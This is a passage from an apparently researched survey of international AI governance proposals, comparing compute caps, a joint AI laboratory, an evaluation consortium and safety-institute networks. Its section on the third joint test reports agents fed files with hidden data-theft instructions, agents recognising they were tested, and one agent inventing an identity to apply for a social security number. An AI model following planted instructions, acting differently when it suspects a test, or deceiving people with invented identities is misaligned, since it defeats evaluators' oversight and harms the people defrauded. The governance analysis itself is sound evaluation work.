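| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

Governments have since written much higher compute thresholds into law, and these trigger duties for developers instead of stopping training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which triggers the Act's testing and security duties. California's law of September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶, the figure from Biden's revoked executive order. California's law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Before that law applies, a developer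 can use almost a hundred times the compute that MAGIC would have allowed.

### Why the cap has to keep falling

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about threefold each year, which weakens a fixed cap. On that trend, the requirement falls by a factor of 27 in three years, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in October 2026 would achieve what had taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in October 2023, which is more than the estimate for GPT-4. A company could then legally train the kind of model the cap had banned.

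Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, suggests that this can happen even sooner. It has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so the formula again gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as for Llama 2. On MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Llama 2 scored about 69%, Phi-4 about 85% and GPT-4 about 86%.

The comparison somewhat overstates the small model's achievement, because MMLU measures only part of what GPT-4 could do and much of Phi-4's training text came from a larger OpenAI model. If MAGIC had kept all large models to itself, outsiders could not have used one to generate training text, so efficiency outside the laboratory might have improved more slowly.

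Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw the problem and proposed that MAGIC lower the threshold over time. To keep pace with a threefold yearly improvement, the limit would have had to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP by October 2026. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, could do that much training in about ten weeks at 40% of their top speed. Each cut in the limit reduces the equipment needed to break the law, so many more people could break it.

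*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a hidden data centre must be to escape inspectors. Satellites can reliably find one that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, largely because of its cooling equipment. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinguishing features. At 40% of top speed, the larger site would use 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and the container in under ten months. Even the original MAGIC limit was therefore low enough for a cheater willing to wait months to exceed it undetected.

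A directory helps here because the cheat would first have to get the chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers using public sources could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Governments could presumably trace many of the rest, but a hundred chips could still easily go missing.

### Hogarth's island and Bengio's network

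Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, published the best-known earlier version of the idea in a Financial Times essay in April 2023. Longreads' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) summarises his main appeal, that companies should collaborate rather than compete, spend more on safety research and accept some government oversight. Hogarth also imagined an "island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, where experts would try to build superhuman AI. Attempts anywhere else would be illegal, and products could leave the island only once they were provably safe.

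MAGIC closely resembles the proposal in Hogarth's essay, but adds a treaty and a number. Two months after the essay was published, the British government put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. The institute has no power to forbid anyone to build a model.

Yoshua Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), published in the Journal of Democracy, proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories in different democracies rather than a single laboratory. Governments would provide most of the funding, but the laboratories would be independent of them. Their only mission would be to build safe AI systems that could defend people against "rogue" ones. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, perhaps pool their computers, and set rules against using the results for military or economic dominance.

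Bengio gives several reasons to avoid a monopoly. Democracies can fail, and if the only country with the most advanced AI became a dictatorship, everyone would be in danger. If one laboratory in a network lost control of its system, the others would have similarly powerful systems to oppose it. Research also tends to go faster when groups try different approaches and share what they learn. He notes that the early advances in deep learning came from just a few laboratories.

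Bengio's plan includes fewer countries than MAGIC, though. He would share some safety methods with China but exclude it from the laboratories, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues hoped that the United States and China would champion MAGIC together. China would have good reason to see a secret network of democracies building superhuman defensive AI as a military alliance. The network might then speed up the arms race Bengio wanted to avoid.

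### One laboratory or several

A single laboratory has a lower risk of theft and accidents than several. Suppose each laboratory has a 2% chance per year of losing a dangerous model. With five laboratories, the yearly risk of at least one loss is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. Bengio's network would also be less varied than it looks, because laboratories that share methods can share a hidden flaw, and all their defensive systems might then fail in the same way.

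MAGIC would, however, be more open to abuse of power than several separate laboratories, because whoever captured it would control the world's only advanced AI, with no comparable laboratory to resist them. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a powerful joint laboratory could in the worst case help an oppressive government monopolise the technology. They also see some promise in such a laboratory, because rival countries could build trust by raising their investments in small steps, each after seeing the other do the same.

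*Taking control* makes the concentration of power worse than in the original paper. MAGIC would run the laboratory, set the limit that keeps everyone else out, and certify the national regulators. Its own researchers would produce the evidence that it was safe to go further, and strict secrecy would make that evidence very hard for outsiders to check. An external safety board with full access could help considerably, but neither paper proposes one or says how member countries would vote.

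Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many groups with different ideas would probably make faster progress on safety than a single one, and they suggest fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a looser alternative. They also mention a "compute bank" that would let outside researchers work remotely under supervision. These changes would make MAGIC somewhat more like Bengio's network, but also somewhat less secure.

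The single laboratory seems the better design for a slow and cautious research programme as long as its governors stay honest, but there is little reason to assume they would over the decades it might take. Bengio's design is less vulnerable to bad governors, though it requires several institutions to keep the same secrets.

### Later treaty drafts

In November 2023 Miotti published a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. It bans civilian and military development, possession and use of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulates those above 10²¹. Governments would review the upper limit every year in Geneva and promise to negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce it. The draft does not include MAGIC as such, although the agency would do research.

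The lower limit is very strict, since GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute and sixteen H100s could exceed it in less than two days. The definition of FLOP, however, is too loose. It counts only 32-bit operations, but developers do most of their training with 16-bit or smaller numbers, so a lawyer could argue that the cap hardly applied to anyone. Countries would also report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could veto any action.

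Most later proposals set different compute limits from MAGIC's. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several of them. The 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and others to limit extinction risk for at least 20 years, bans training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and requires a licence for those above 10²⁵. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) has the same two limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), describes a "Compute Pause Button", with a ban on runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use the same limit as MAGIC.

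| Proposal or law | Ban above (FLOP) | Oversight above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (October 2023) | 10²⁴ | No figure |
| Miotti's draft treaty (November 2023) | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ |
| *A Narrow Path* (2025 edition) | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| Compute Pause Button (2025) | 10²⁵ | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues (November 2025) | 10²⁴ | 10²² |
| EU AI Act | No ban | 10²⁵ |
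| California and New York | No ban | 10²⁶ |

The limit Miotti proposed thus rose a thousandfold in about 18 months, although the MAGIC paper had said it should fall. Had it fallen threefold a year, it would have been near 2 × 10²³ FLOP by April 2025, about 5,000 times lower than the limit in *A Narrow Path*. Miotti's limit probably rose for political reasons. By 2025 a limit of 10²⁴ would have outlawed models that many people used every day, while 10²⁷ would only have stopped companies from using much more compute. As larger models come into daily use, the lowest limit that anyone is likely to accept rises, even though better algorithms lower the limit that would be safe.

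Scher and colleagues avoid part of this conflict by letting people keep using existing models and banning only new training. They also address the consequence of a falling cap more directly than the MAGIC paper does. If algorithms keep improving, home computers will eventually be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. They would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and officials would interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

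This closes a gap, but it means telling scientists which ideas they may work on. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse such powers, though they think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny. They would postpone the joint laboratory because they think nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, whether at a company or an international laboratory. A monitored global project could later be one of the conditions for lifting the ban.

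*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a milder treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. AI safety institutes would oversee development above a compute threshold and could pause it if they found the risk too high. Companies could otherwise continue training.

### Joint laboratories without a ban

Many people who call for a "CERN for AI" want a shared laboratory without a monopoly. According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the Simon Institute, a Geneva organisation, counted 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that used the label. These included a public rival to commercial laboratories, an institute for testing models and a plan to expand European computing power. Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project, which would study safety with companies' cooperation, is another proposal that is less restrictive than MAGIC.

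Miles Brundage, one of Ho's co-authors, later outlined a more ambitious version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. His laboratory would develop AI for civilian use worldwide and eventually become the leading developer by pooling resources. It would therefore depend more on having rich members than on a ban.

European plans are smaller. In *CERN for AI*, Pataki, Reddel and Juijn suggest one centre for researchers and up to five for computers, open to like-minded countries outside the EU. CFG's later design, *Building CERN for AI*, would keep member countries in control, allow Britain, Switzerland and Canada to join at the start, and use tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology. Neither the United States nor China is among the founders, so a European laboratory would add a competitor to the race that MAGIC was supposed to end, though it could still be useful for science and for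 Europe's independence. The European Commission has also adopted the "CERN for AI" label, but an opinion article in Science|Business, *The European Commission is playing with words*, complains that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what is needed.

Other designs stay closer to the original aim. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), of the Canadian think tank CIGI, discuss a joint international laboratory as a response to the risks of highly advanced AI. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* addresses the risk that a central body becomes tyrannical. An international organisation would control compute, but every member country could monitor and halt dangerous AI development worldwide, including the organisation's own. This does address the risk of capture, although a laboratory that dozens of governments can halt might make little progress.

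Some company leaders also like the idea in principle. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company joined it. He replied, "I think so," and added that he had always dreamed of a scientific collaboration as AGI came close, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). MAGIC's ban was meant to ensure that all the companies would pause, but no government has adopted such a ban.

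## The international consortium to evaluate AI risks

In October 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of AI developers and outside evaluators, who look for dangerous abilities in models built by others. The consortium would organise the people who test frontier AI and act as a go-between for its members and governments. Companies would continue to build frontier AI, whereas MAGIC, proposed the same month, would have taken that work away from them.

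### Six evaluators in September 2023

Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six outside evaluators of frontier AI that were publicly known in September 2023, though they did not claim that the list was complete:

| Evaluator | What it tested for | Known partners |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | Deception, models that copy themselves | Anthropic, OpenAI, the British government's taskforce |
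| Apollo Research | Models that only pretend to share their developers' aims | None known |
| Palisade Research | Cyberattacks, models that copy themselves | None known |
| RAND Corporation | Biological and cyber risks | The British government's taskforce |
| Scale AI | Factual accuracy, reasoning, responsibility | None known |
| Stanford Existential Risk Initiative | Deception, models' awareness of their situation | None known |

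Three of the six worked on deception, and none worked on AI that concentrates economic or political power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted tests for all "societal-scale" risks, meaning dangers to whole nations or to large systems such as finance and supply chains. They thought the outside evaluators working with leading companies looked only at extreme risks, which might kill tens of thousands of people.

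They also thought that only RAND had a strong record of objective research, and that the others had close ties to the companies they evaluated. This was partly unavoidable in such a small field. But companies rarely gave outsiders access through an open application process, so it helped to know someone at the company. (One of the paper's 15 authors worked at Apollo Research.)

Evaluators had no public forum for sharing results and no agreed definitions or report format. An evaluator who found that a popular test was flawed could tell friends or publish a paper, and hope that the right people read it.

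The most serious problem was a possible race to the bottom. If a law requires an evaluation before release but lets the developer choose the evaluator, the most lenient evaluator gets the most customers and strict ones lose work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe a slower effect, in which evaluators who rarely find dangers spend less on looking for them, so they find even fewer, and reporting one becomes more awkward each year.

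### Sorting, accrediting and assigning

A developer would apply to the consortium before training a model. The consortium would class the model as "frontier" or "fringe", mainly by the compute used to train it, though the paper gives no figure. Evaluators would search frontier models for unexpected abilities throughout training. They would test fringe models, which resemble the previous generation, just as strictly for known dangers, but without the open-ended search. Software might eventually do much of this testing.

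When a new generation appeared, the old frontier models would become fringe models. The threshold would therefore rise over time, whereas MAGIC's cap was supposed to fall. A rising threshold makes sense for deciding where to send scarce experts. However, an old model can gain abilities when someone connects it to new tools, and evaluators would no longer be required to look for unexpected abilities in it. The paper also leaves open how to classify a frontier model that another company has trained further.

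The consortium would accredit evaluators separately for each kind of risk, on the advice of expert panels without conflicts of interest. It would issue only a few certificates for each risk, so that evaluators would compete to have the best methods. The consortium would also assign evaluations and fix their prices, which would stop developers from shopping around and let it pay more for evaluations of neglected risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that American competition law might forbid the price-fixing without an exemption. The limit on certificates would also protect evaluators that already had one, and could leave too few evaluators in a busy year. The paper suggests recruiting academics to fill the gap.

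Several evaluators would each test every frontier model and recommend approving or rejecting it. If three evaluators each had an independent 30% chance of missing a danger, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. The real benefit would be smaller, since evaluators who use the same tests tend to miss the same dangers.

To protect evaluators from pressure, the consortium could hide their identities from developers, though according to the proposal this would probably not work in a field where people know each other. The proposal also suggests that people with a conflict of interest could join as non-voting members. A strict rule would leave very few voters, because evaluators earn their living from evaluations.

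### Governance and precedents

Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave the final form of governance open. They want the consortium to be independent and open about its work, to include experts from poorer countries, and not to serve any one nation's ambitions. Developers' fees, government money or both could fund it. They like CERN's system of contributions and equal votes.

The proposed consortium's precedents include some little-known bodies. The Geosynthetic Institute accredits laboratories that test fabrics used in soil, and its members include manufacturers, laboratories and government agencies. FIRST, a forum of cybersecurity response teams, has to agree on standards quickly because new attacks keep appearing. The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council sets rules for handling card data. Card companies enforce these rules through their contracts with shops, but the AI consortium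 would have no comparable contract with developers.

The consortium would have a harder task than Quality Assurance International, which certifies organic food. A country can keep out falsely labelled food that its neighbour allows into shops, but an AI model that one country fails to check can also harm people in the others.

### What happens after a dangerous finding

Suppose a company applies to train its largest model yet. The consortium classes it as a frontier model and assigns two evaluators to test whether it can carry out cyberattacks. Halfway through training, one evaluator finds that the model can break into a realistic copy of a hospital's network without help, but the other finds nothing.

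The first evaluator recommends rejection and the second recommends approval. The paper has no rule for settling the disagreement. If the consortium repeats the test and confirms the danger, it can warn the other evaluators and developers, much as security researchers warn each other about newly discovered software flaws. It can also add the hospital test to its standards and advise governments.

The consortium would next try to coordinate a response. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a proposal for "coordinated pausing", in which developers agree in advance that, after such a finding, they will all pause work on any model that may have the same ability. They do not want pausing to be the only option, and they say little research existed on who should decide or what other restrictions to use.

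The consortium would mainly have power over the evaluators, who need its certificates. It cannot compel the company to stop training, or its rivals to join the pause. A government could make accredited evaluations a condition of release, which would keep the model off the market in that country, but the company might still use the model internally or release it elsewhere. A company that never applied would not be tested.

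### The failures they foresaw, and a five-step plan

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several ways the consortium could fail. It might become a lobby for developers and evaluators, or fall too far behind the companies' technology to be useful. Some companies might join only to learn from others or to shape the tests in their own interest. If talented staff left or governments took control, it could become a "zombie" organisation that still exists but achieves little. It might also set standards that nobody has to follow. This seems the most likely failure, since enforcement depends entirely on governments.

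The plan for creating the consortium has five steps: ask stakeholders for feedback, do more research, hold workshops, write a final proposal and raise money for it, then form the consortium. The plan has no deadlines or budget. According to the proposal, a small trial with a few evaluators and one willing company might be necessary first. Nobody has set up the consortium.

### The international network of AI safety institutes

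Governments created the nearest equivalent to the proposed consortium, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, a year after Britain announced its AI Safety Institute. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Developers and private evaluators are not members. The network does not accredit anyone, assign evaluations or approve models.

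It has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents. The United States did not take part, although it sent a representative to that month's directors' meeting, as the Australian government reported.

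*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in the three joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third test, but there is no record of it running a model in any of them. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national wealth does not fully explain the division of work. Adan and colleagues cannot tell whether either country wanted a larger role. As of November 2026, they had found no fourth joint test.

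In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "AI Safety" from the name. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members, including the United States, were still listed in July 2026, when the network published its first guidance for outside evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, summarises the advice: define what a test is for, make results comparable, try hard to draw out what the model can do, and keep good records.

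This guidance addresses the lack of shared standards that Gruetzemacher and colleagues complained about, though evaluators can ignore it. The members have not agreed on what to publish. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the tension between explaining a method fully and preventing someone from using the explanation to reproduce a dangerous ability.

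On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris, promising a common framework for evaluating frontier models and recognising the network's role in making results comparable. The signatories, listed in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but only four of the network's ten members: Britain, Canada, France and Japan. Developers promised to support independent evaluations "where appropriate", which leaves them ample room to decline. Some members are also working in pairs. In October, Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

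### Companies still choose their evaluators

The conditions for a race to the bottom remain. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), most outside evaluations are either volunteered for or paid for by the company being evaluated, which controls the terms in both cases. The White House accord of September 2026 also leaves companies to hire their own auditors.

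In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators more access, letting them work inside the companies' laboratories with "employee-like" privileges and examine models before release. But *Key Institutional Considerations* reports that disputes over publishing the findings were already threatening the evaluators' independence, and that limits on time and information raised doubts about the quality of their work.

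*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that evaluators should, at minimum, have full editorial control, disclose their conflicts of interest, and never receive payments that depend on the result. It also warns against excluding everyone who has had a connection with a developer, because few people have the skills. These terms are sensible, but an evaluator negotiating alone has little power to insist on them. A consortium that assigned the work could require every developer to accept them.

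### What a test result can trigger

The consortium would need test results reliable enough to justify stopping a company's work. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third joint test, which shows how hard such results are to produce. The test was meant to improve methods rather than judge models, and the report does not name the models tested.

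In the part on fraud and leaks of private information, two models acted as agents with simulated tools. Both received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but the agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction to steal data. The larger model behaved acceptably in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%.

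Suppose a pause began automatically whenever an agent passed fewer than half of its tasks. If a model passed 46% of 156 tasks, the usual margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, so its true pass rate could be above half. The pass rate also reflected both dangerous behavior and ordinary mistakes, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or using a tool incorrectly.

The results also depended on the choice of judge. Two other language models graded the agents. One disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the humans, and they were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adding more tasks would narrow the margin of error but would not correct a judge's bias.

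Some agents also appeared to recognise that they were in a test. In the English tasks, Seah and colleagues noticed this at least twice with the larger model and five times with the smaller one. One agent invented an identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while describing the task as a simulation to use "responsibly and ethically". It may have behaved worse because it thought nothing was real, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better when it knows someone is testing it. Recognising a test can therefore make a model seem more or less dangerous than it is, and seven cases are too few to show which is more common.

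More realistic tools would make a test harder to recognise but can also make it harder to contain. The network used only simulated tools, partly to avoid accidents. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a company testing its agents, had set up a test incorrectly and let the agents connect to the internet, according to The News' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents*. OpenAI said it would bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other laboratories to agree on safer methods for high-risk tests. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had wanted an independent organiser to bring together much the same groups.

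## The proposals side by side

The evaluation consortium was the last of the eight designs published between April and October 2023. All eight involve an international body, whose role would range from offering advice to holding a world monopoly on advanced AI.

| Design | Mandate | Trigger | Members | Strongest power | Role of companies | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Reuel | Policy advice and technical tools | None | Governments, companies, nonprofits, universities | Expert advice | Backers | Found the agency at once |
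| OpenAI | Reduce existential risk from superintelligence | Capability or compute threshold, no figure | Not stated | Restricting deployment | Open their projects to inspection | Companies adopt some rules voluntarily |
| Ho and colleagues | Science, standards, access and safety research | Advanced systems with global risks, no figure | Governments, perhaps companies and civil society | Monitoring compliance | Supply models and researchers | No overall sequence |
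| Trager and colleagues | Certify national regulators | 10²⁴ FLOP (sample figure for a licence) | Certified countries | Trade bans, imposed by members | Obtain national licences | Agree on milestones at a summit |
| Bremmer and Suleyman | Establish facts, restrain the arms race, handle crises | "Extremely dangerous" model, undefined | Governments and companies | Taking down a model | Sign the agreements | Agree on principles |
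| Kissinger and Allison | Prevent catastrophe and the spread of dangerous AI | None | United States and China, then others | None stated | Obey national rules | Private talks between Biden and Xi |
| Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC) | Build advanced AI safely, as the only builder | 10²⁴ FLOP | Countries that sign a treaty | Banning all other large training runs | Give up frontier training | Bans in the United States and a few other countries |
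| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Organise the evaluation of AI risks | Compute relative to the frontier, no figure | Developers and evaluators | Accrediting evaluators | Apply before training | Ask stakeholders for feedback |

Only two designs give a figure for their trigger, and it is the same one.

### Which functions attracted the most designs

*International AI Institutions*, a 2023 survey by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos for the Legal Priorities Project (now LawAI), sorts proposals into seven models according to what the institution would do. It covers only proposals for new institutions, so it leaves out plans to give the work to existing bodies such as the OECD.

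The next table applies their seven models to the eight designs. The placements are inferences from the texts and include optional tasks.

| Model | Designs that include it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Ho, Bremmer and Suleyman, Gruetzemacher | 3 |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Ho, Bremmer and Suleyman, Kissinger and Allison | 3 |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Marcus and Reuel, Ho, Trager, Bremmer and Suleyman, Gruetzemacher | 5 |
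| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | OpenAI, Ho, Trager, Bremmer and Suleyman, Kissinger and Allison, MAGIC | 6 |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Bremmer and Suleyman, Gruetzemacher | 2 |
| International joint research | Marcus and Reuel, OpenAI, Ho, MAGIC | 4 |
| Distribution of benefits | Ho, Trager, MAGIC | 3 |

The boundaries between the models are unclear. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that their consortium would "directly embody" enforcement, but this overstates its power, since it cannot compel a developer to do anything. They also give Trager and colleagues' organisation as an example of norm-setting, although its trade bans look much more like enforcement.

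Most of the designs include some enforcement, but very few include plans for an emergency, perhaps because people designing a system to prevent disasters don't like to plan for its failure. Distributing benefits also got little attention, although it was what many governments wanted most when they met in Geneva in 2026. Trager and colleagues treat it as a side task that a separate organisation could take on.

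### A dangerous model from a third country

Suppose a company in a country other than the United States or China trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights. Testers later find that the model helps users make a pathogen. The training run used 50 times MAGIC's compute limit and about two and a half times the estimated compute for GPT-4. It would have taken nearly five months on 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. The country has joined each proposed body that would let it join.

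MAGIC would act first. The country's government would have ordered cloud companies to block the training run, so the model should never have existed. If the government refused to enforce the ban, the other members would stop exporting advanced chips to that country. Hausenloy and colleagues give no procedure for a model that is already online. Members would presumably use their own laws to delete the copies they could find. The company's existing chips would keep working, so it could start on another model.

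Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, the national regulator would also act before training. The company would need a licence, and either the company or a third party would have to evaluate the risks. The regulator would control access to the finished model and require measures against unauthorised copying of its weights, so publishing them would presumably need the regulator's approval. After the discovery, the country could punish the company under the new liability laws that Trager and colleagues want. If the country refused, the international organisation could withdraw its certificate, and other members would restrict trade with it in AI products and chips.

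A company might train a model while its country holds a certificate, and a foreign business might build a product on the weights before the country loses the certificate. Trager and colleagues do not say whether the business could still sell that product in certified countries.

The company would also apply to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' consortium before training. In October 2023 the consortium would probably have classed a model of this size as frontier, since the paper put that line at roughly the generation of GPT-4. Several evaluators would then have looked for dangers during training and could have recommended rejecting the model. But this all depends on the company applying. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that catching developers who bypass the consortium is not its job, and they name open-source projects and rogue states as particular worries. After the release, the consortium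 could warn other developers and try to coordinate a response, but it would have no power over a state that refused to act.

OpenAI's agency might have done nothing, because a model with two and a half times GPT-4's compute could easily fall under OpenAI's exemption for weaker models. That exemption covered GPT-4, but OpenAI gave no figure for the threshold, so this is an inference. If the model did cross the threshold, the agency could inspect it before release and forbid the company to publish the weights. OpenAI lists no power over weights already published and no penalty for a state that refuses to comply. An agency that copied the IAEA closely would report such a state to the UN Security Council, a route that Trager and colleagues reject as highly politicised and too slow for AI.

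In Ho and colleagues' scheme, the Governance Organization would have set a safety standard and might have checked whether the country applied it. If the government refused, other countries could deny it AI technology or computing power, or block its AI exports. Ho and colleagues list these measures as possible incentives, so using them as penalties here is an inference. They describe no emergency procedure, though the Frontier AI Collaborative's own models could help detect misuse of a model already in circulation.

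Kissinger and Allison's early steps concern only the United States and China, so they would not cover the company. *The Path to AI Arms Control* gives nobody power over a third country's model and sets no consequence for refusing. If the two powers behaved as Washington and Moscow did over the spread of nuclear weapons, they would jointly press the country, but this too is an inference. It is plausible, since Trager and colleagues, who generally expect the great powers to disagree about AI, note that the permanent members of the Security Council all want to prevent smaller actors from threatening them with open-source models.

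Bremmer and Suleyman come closest to describing this case. After the discovery, their crisis board could take the model down or direct national authorities to do so. They also want the United States and China to build safety limits into open-source software that would block, for example, instructions for making pandemic pathogens. They don't say what happens if a state refuses a takedown order. The "interventionist cybertools" they mention might be a last resort, but that is a guess.

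Marcus and Reuel's agency would be the last to act and would do the least. It could bring experts together and advise the government. Their article does not discuss a case like this, but an agency that could only advise could do nothing if the government ignored it.

People would still have copies of the model whichever design governments had chosen. The case also assumes that everyone accepts the testers' finding. A government wanting to protect its national champion could challenge it, and most of the designs do not specify who would settle the dispute.

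### Before training, before release, or afterwards

The pathogen case suggests that what a design does between training and release matters more than what it does before or after, because that is the only time an authority can both test the model and prevent its spread. Before training, the authority knows how much compute the company plans to use, but not whether the model will help anyone make a pathogen, so a ban based on compute would also stop many harmless models. After release, the authority can learn what the model does but can't recall it.

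The proposals from OpenAI, Trager and colleagues, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues would all use this period, as would the American tests that Kissinger and Allison wanted. MAGIC's supporters can reasonably reply that some models may be dangerous before training ends, or that thieves may steal the weights before the tests are finished. Whether a ban's benefits outweigh its drawbacks depends largely on how likely those events are.

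### Who has to agree, and about what

A body that governs states can put pressure on even rich countries by withholding trade. One that deals with companies has closer contact with the people who understand the models, but often only with those who choose to cooperate. Trager and colleagues partly combine the two approaches by letting their organisation monitor companies directly at a government's request.

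The designs also differ on how many countries should be involved at the start. Kissinger and Allison begin with two, while Bremmer and Suleyman want their bodies to operate universally, with the support of every major AI player. Most of the others allow a smaller start than that. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine national bans in the United States and a few other countries developing into a treaty, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues would consider national consortia. Trager and colleagues observe that a club of friendly countries would share secrets more freely. But the country in the pathogen case could easily be outside the club and have less reason to accept its rules. A club that included the main chip suppliers could still put a lot of pressure on that country.

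The proposals also disagree about which harms a global agency should handle. The pathogen example doesn't show this, because almost everyone would call a pathogen serious. Suppose the testers had found instead that the model rejected women's job applications. Marcus and Reuel's agency would be designed for problems like this, while OpenAI's would leave them to national governments. MAGIC would still have banned the model because of its size. Trager and colleagues think their approach could cover algorithmic bias as well as threats to public safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would include discrimination if it was widespread enough, but not ordinary accidents with driverless cars.

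### Which designs could coexist

Several designs fit together well because they do different jobs. Trager and colleagues say that an IPCC-like panel or a CERN-like laboratory could supply research for their organisation's standards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that their consortium could handle certification and inspection within Trager and colleagues' scheme. They add that building agreement on standards is outside the scope of that scheme's organisation. This overstates the gap, because the organisation would develop standards itself. If governments created both bodies, they would have to decide which body's standards to apply.

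MAGIC is the hardest to combine with the others. Hausenloy and colleagues say that a scientific panel or an auditing body could work alongside it. But a country cannot both license and ban a company's training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. MAGIC is therefore incompatible with the main function of Trager and colleagues' licensing scheme, OpenAI's inspectorate and the evaluation consortium, which all assume that companies will keep building frontier models. OpenAI's other idea, a joint project run by governments, could become something like MAGIC if those governments also banned everyone else's projects.

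The remaining conflicts look easier to settle. Kissinger and Allison rejected Marcus's agency, but a purely advisory body would not interfere with talks between the United States and China. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted companies to sign agreements, while Kissinger and Allison expected companies to neglect national interests. Governments could satisfy both pairs by keeping companies out of arms control and including them elsewhere. Bremmer and Suleyman already accepted that some matters are best left to governments.

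For the pathogen case, a sensible combination would be national licences, accredited evaluators who test the model before anyone publishes the weights, and a crisis board to handle models that escape anyway. An understanding between the United States and China would help if a third country refused to cooperate. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts overlapping institutions like these on a larger scale. They are easier to start but can be confusing to deal with. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that even their own consortium might make coordination harder by adding another layer of communication.

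### How independent were the proposals?

Eight groups reaching similar conclusions would be impressive if they had worked separately, but many of the people involved knew each other's work or had helped with it:

- Miles Brundage, whom OpenAI thanks in its proposal, co-wrote Ho and colleagues' paper.
- Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and Allison Carnegie worked on both Ho and colleagues' paper and Trager and colleagues'.
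- Anka Reuel co-wrote the call for an International Agency for AI in April and Trager and colleagues' plan in August.
- Lennart Heim, a co-author of Trager and colleagues' plan, commented on the consortium proposal. MAGIC's authors use his estimate of how many organisations could train a leading model.
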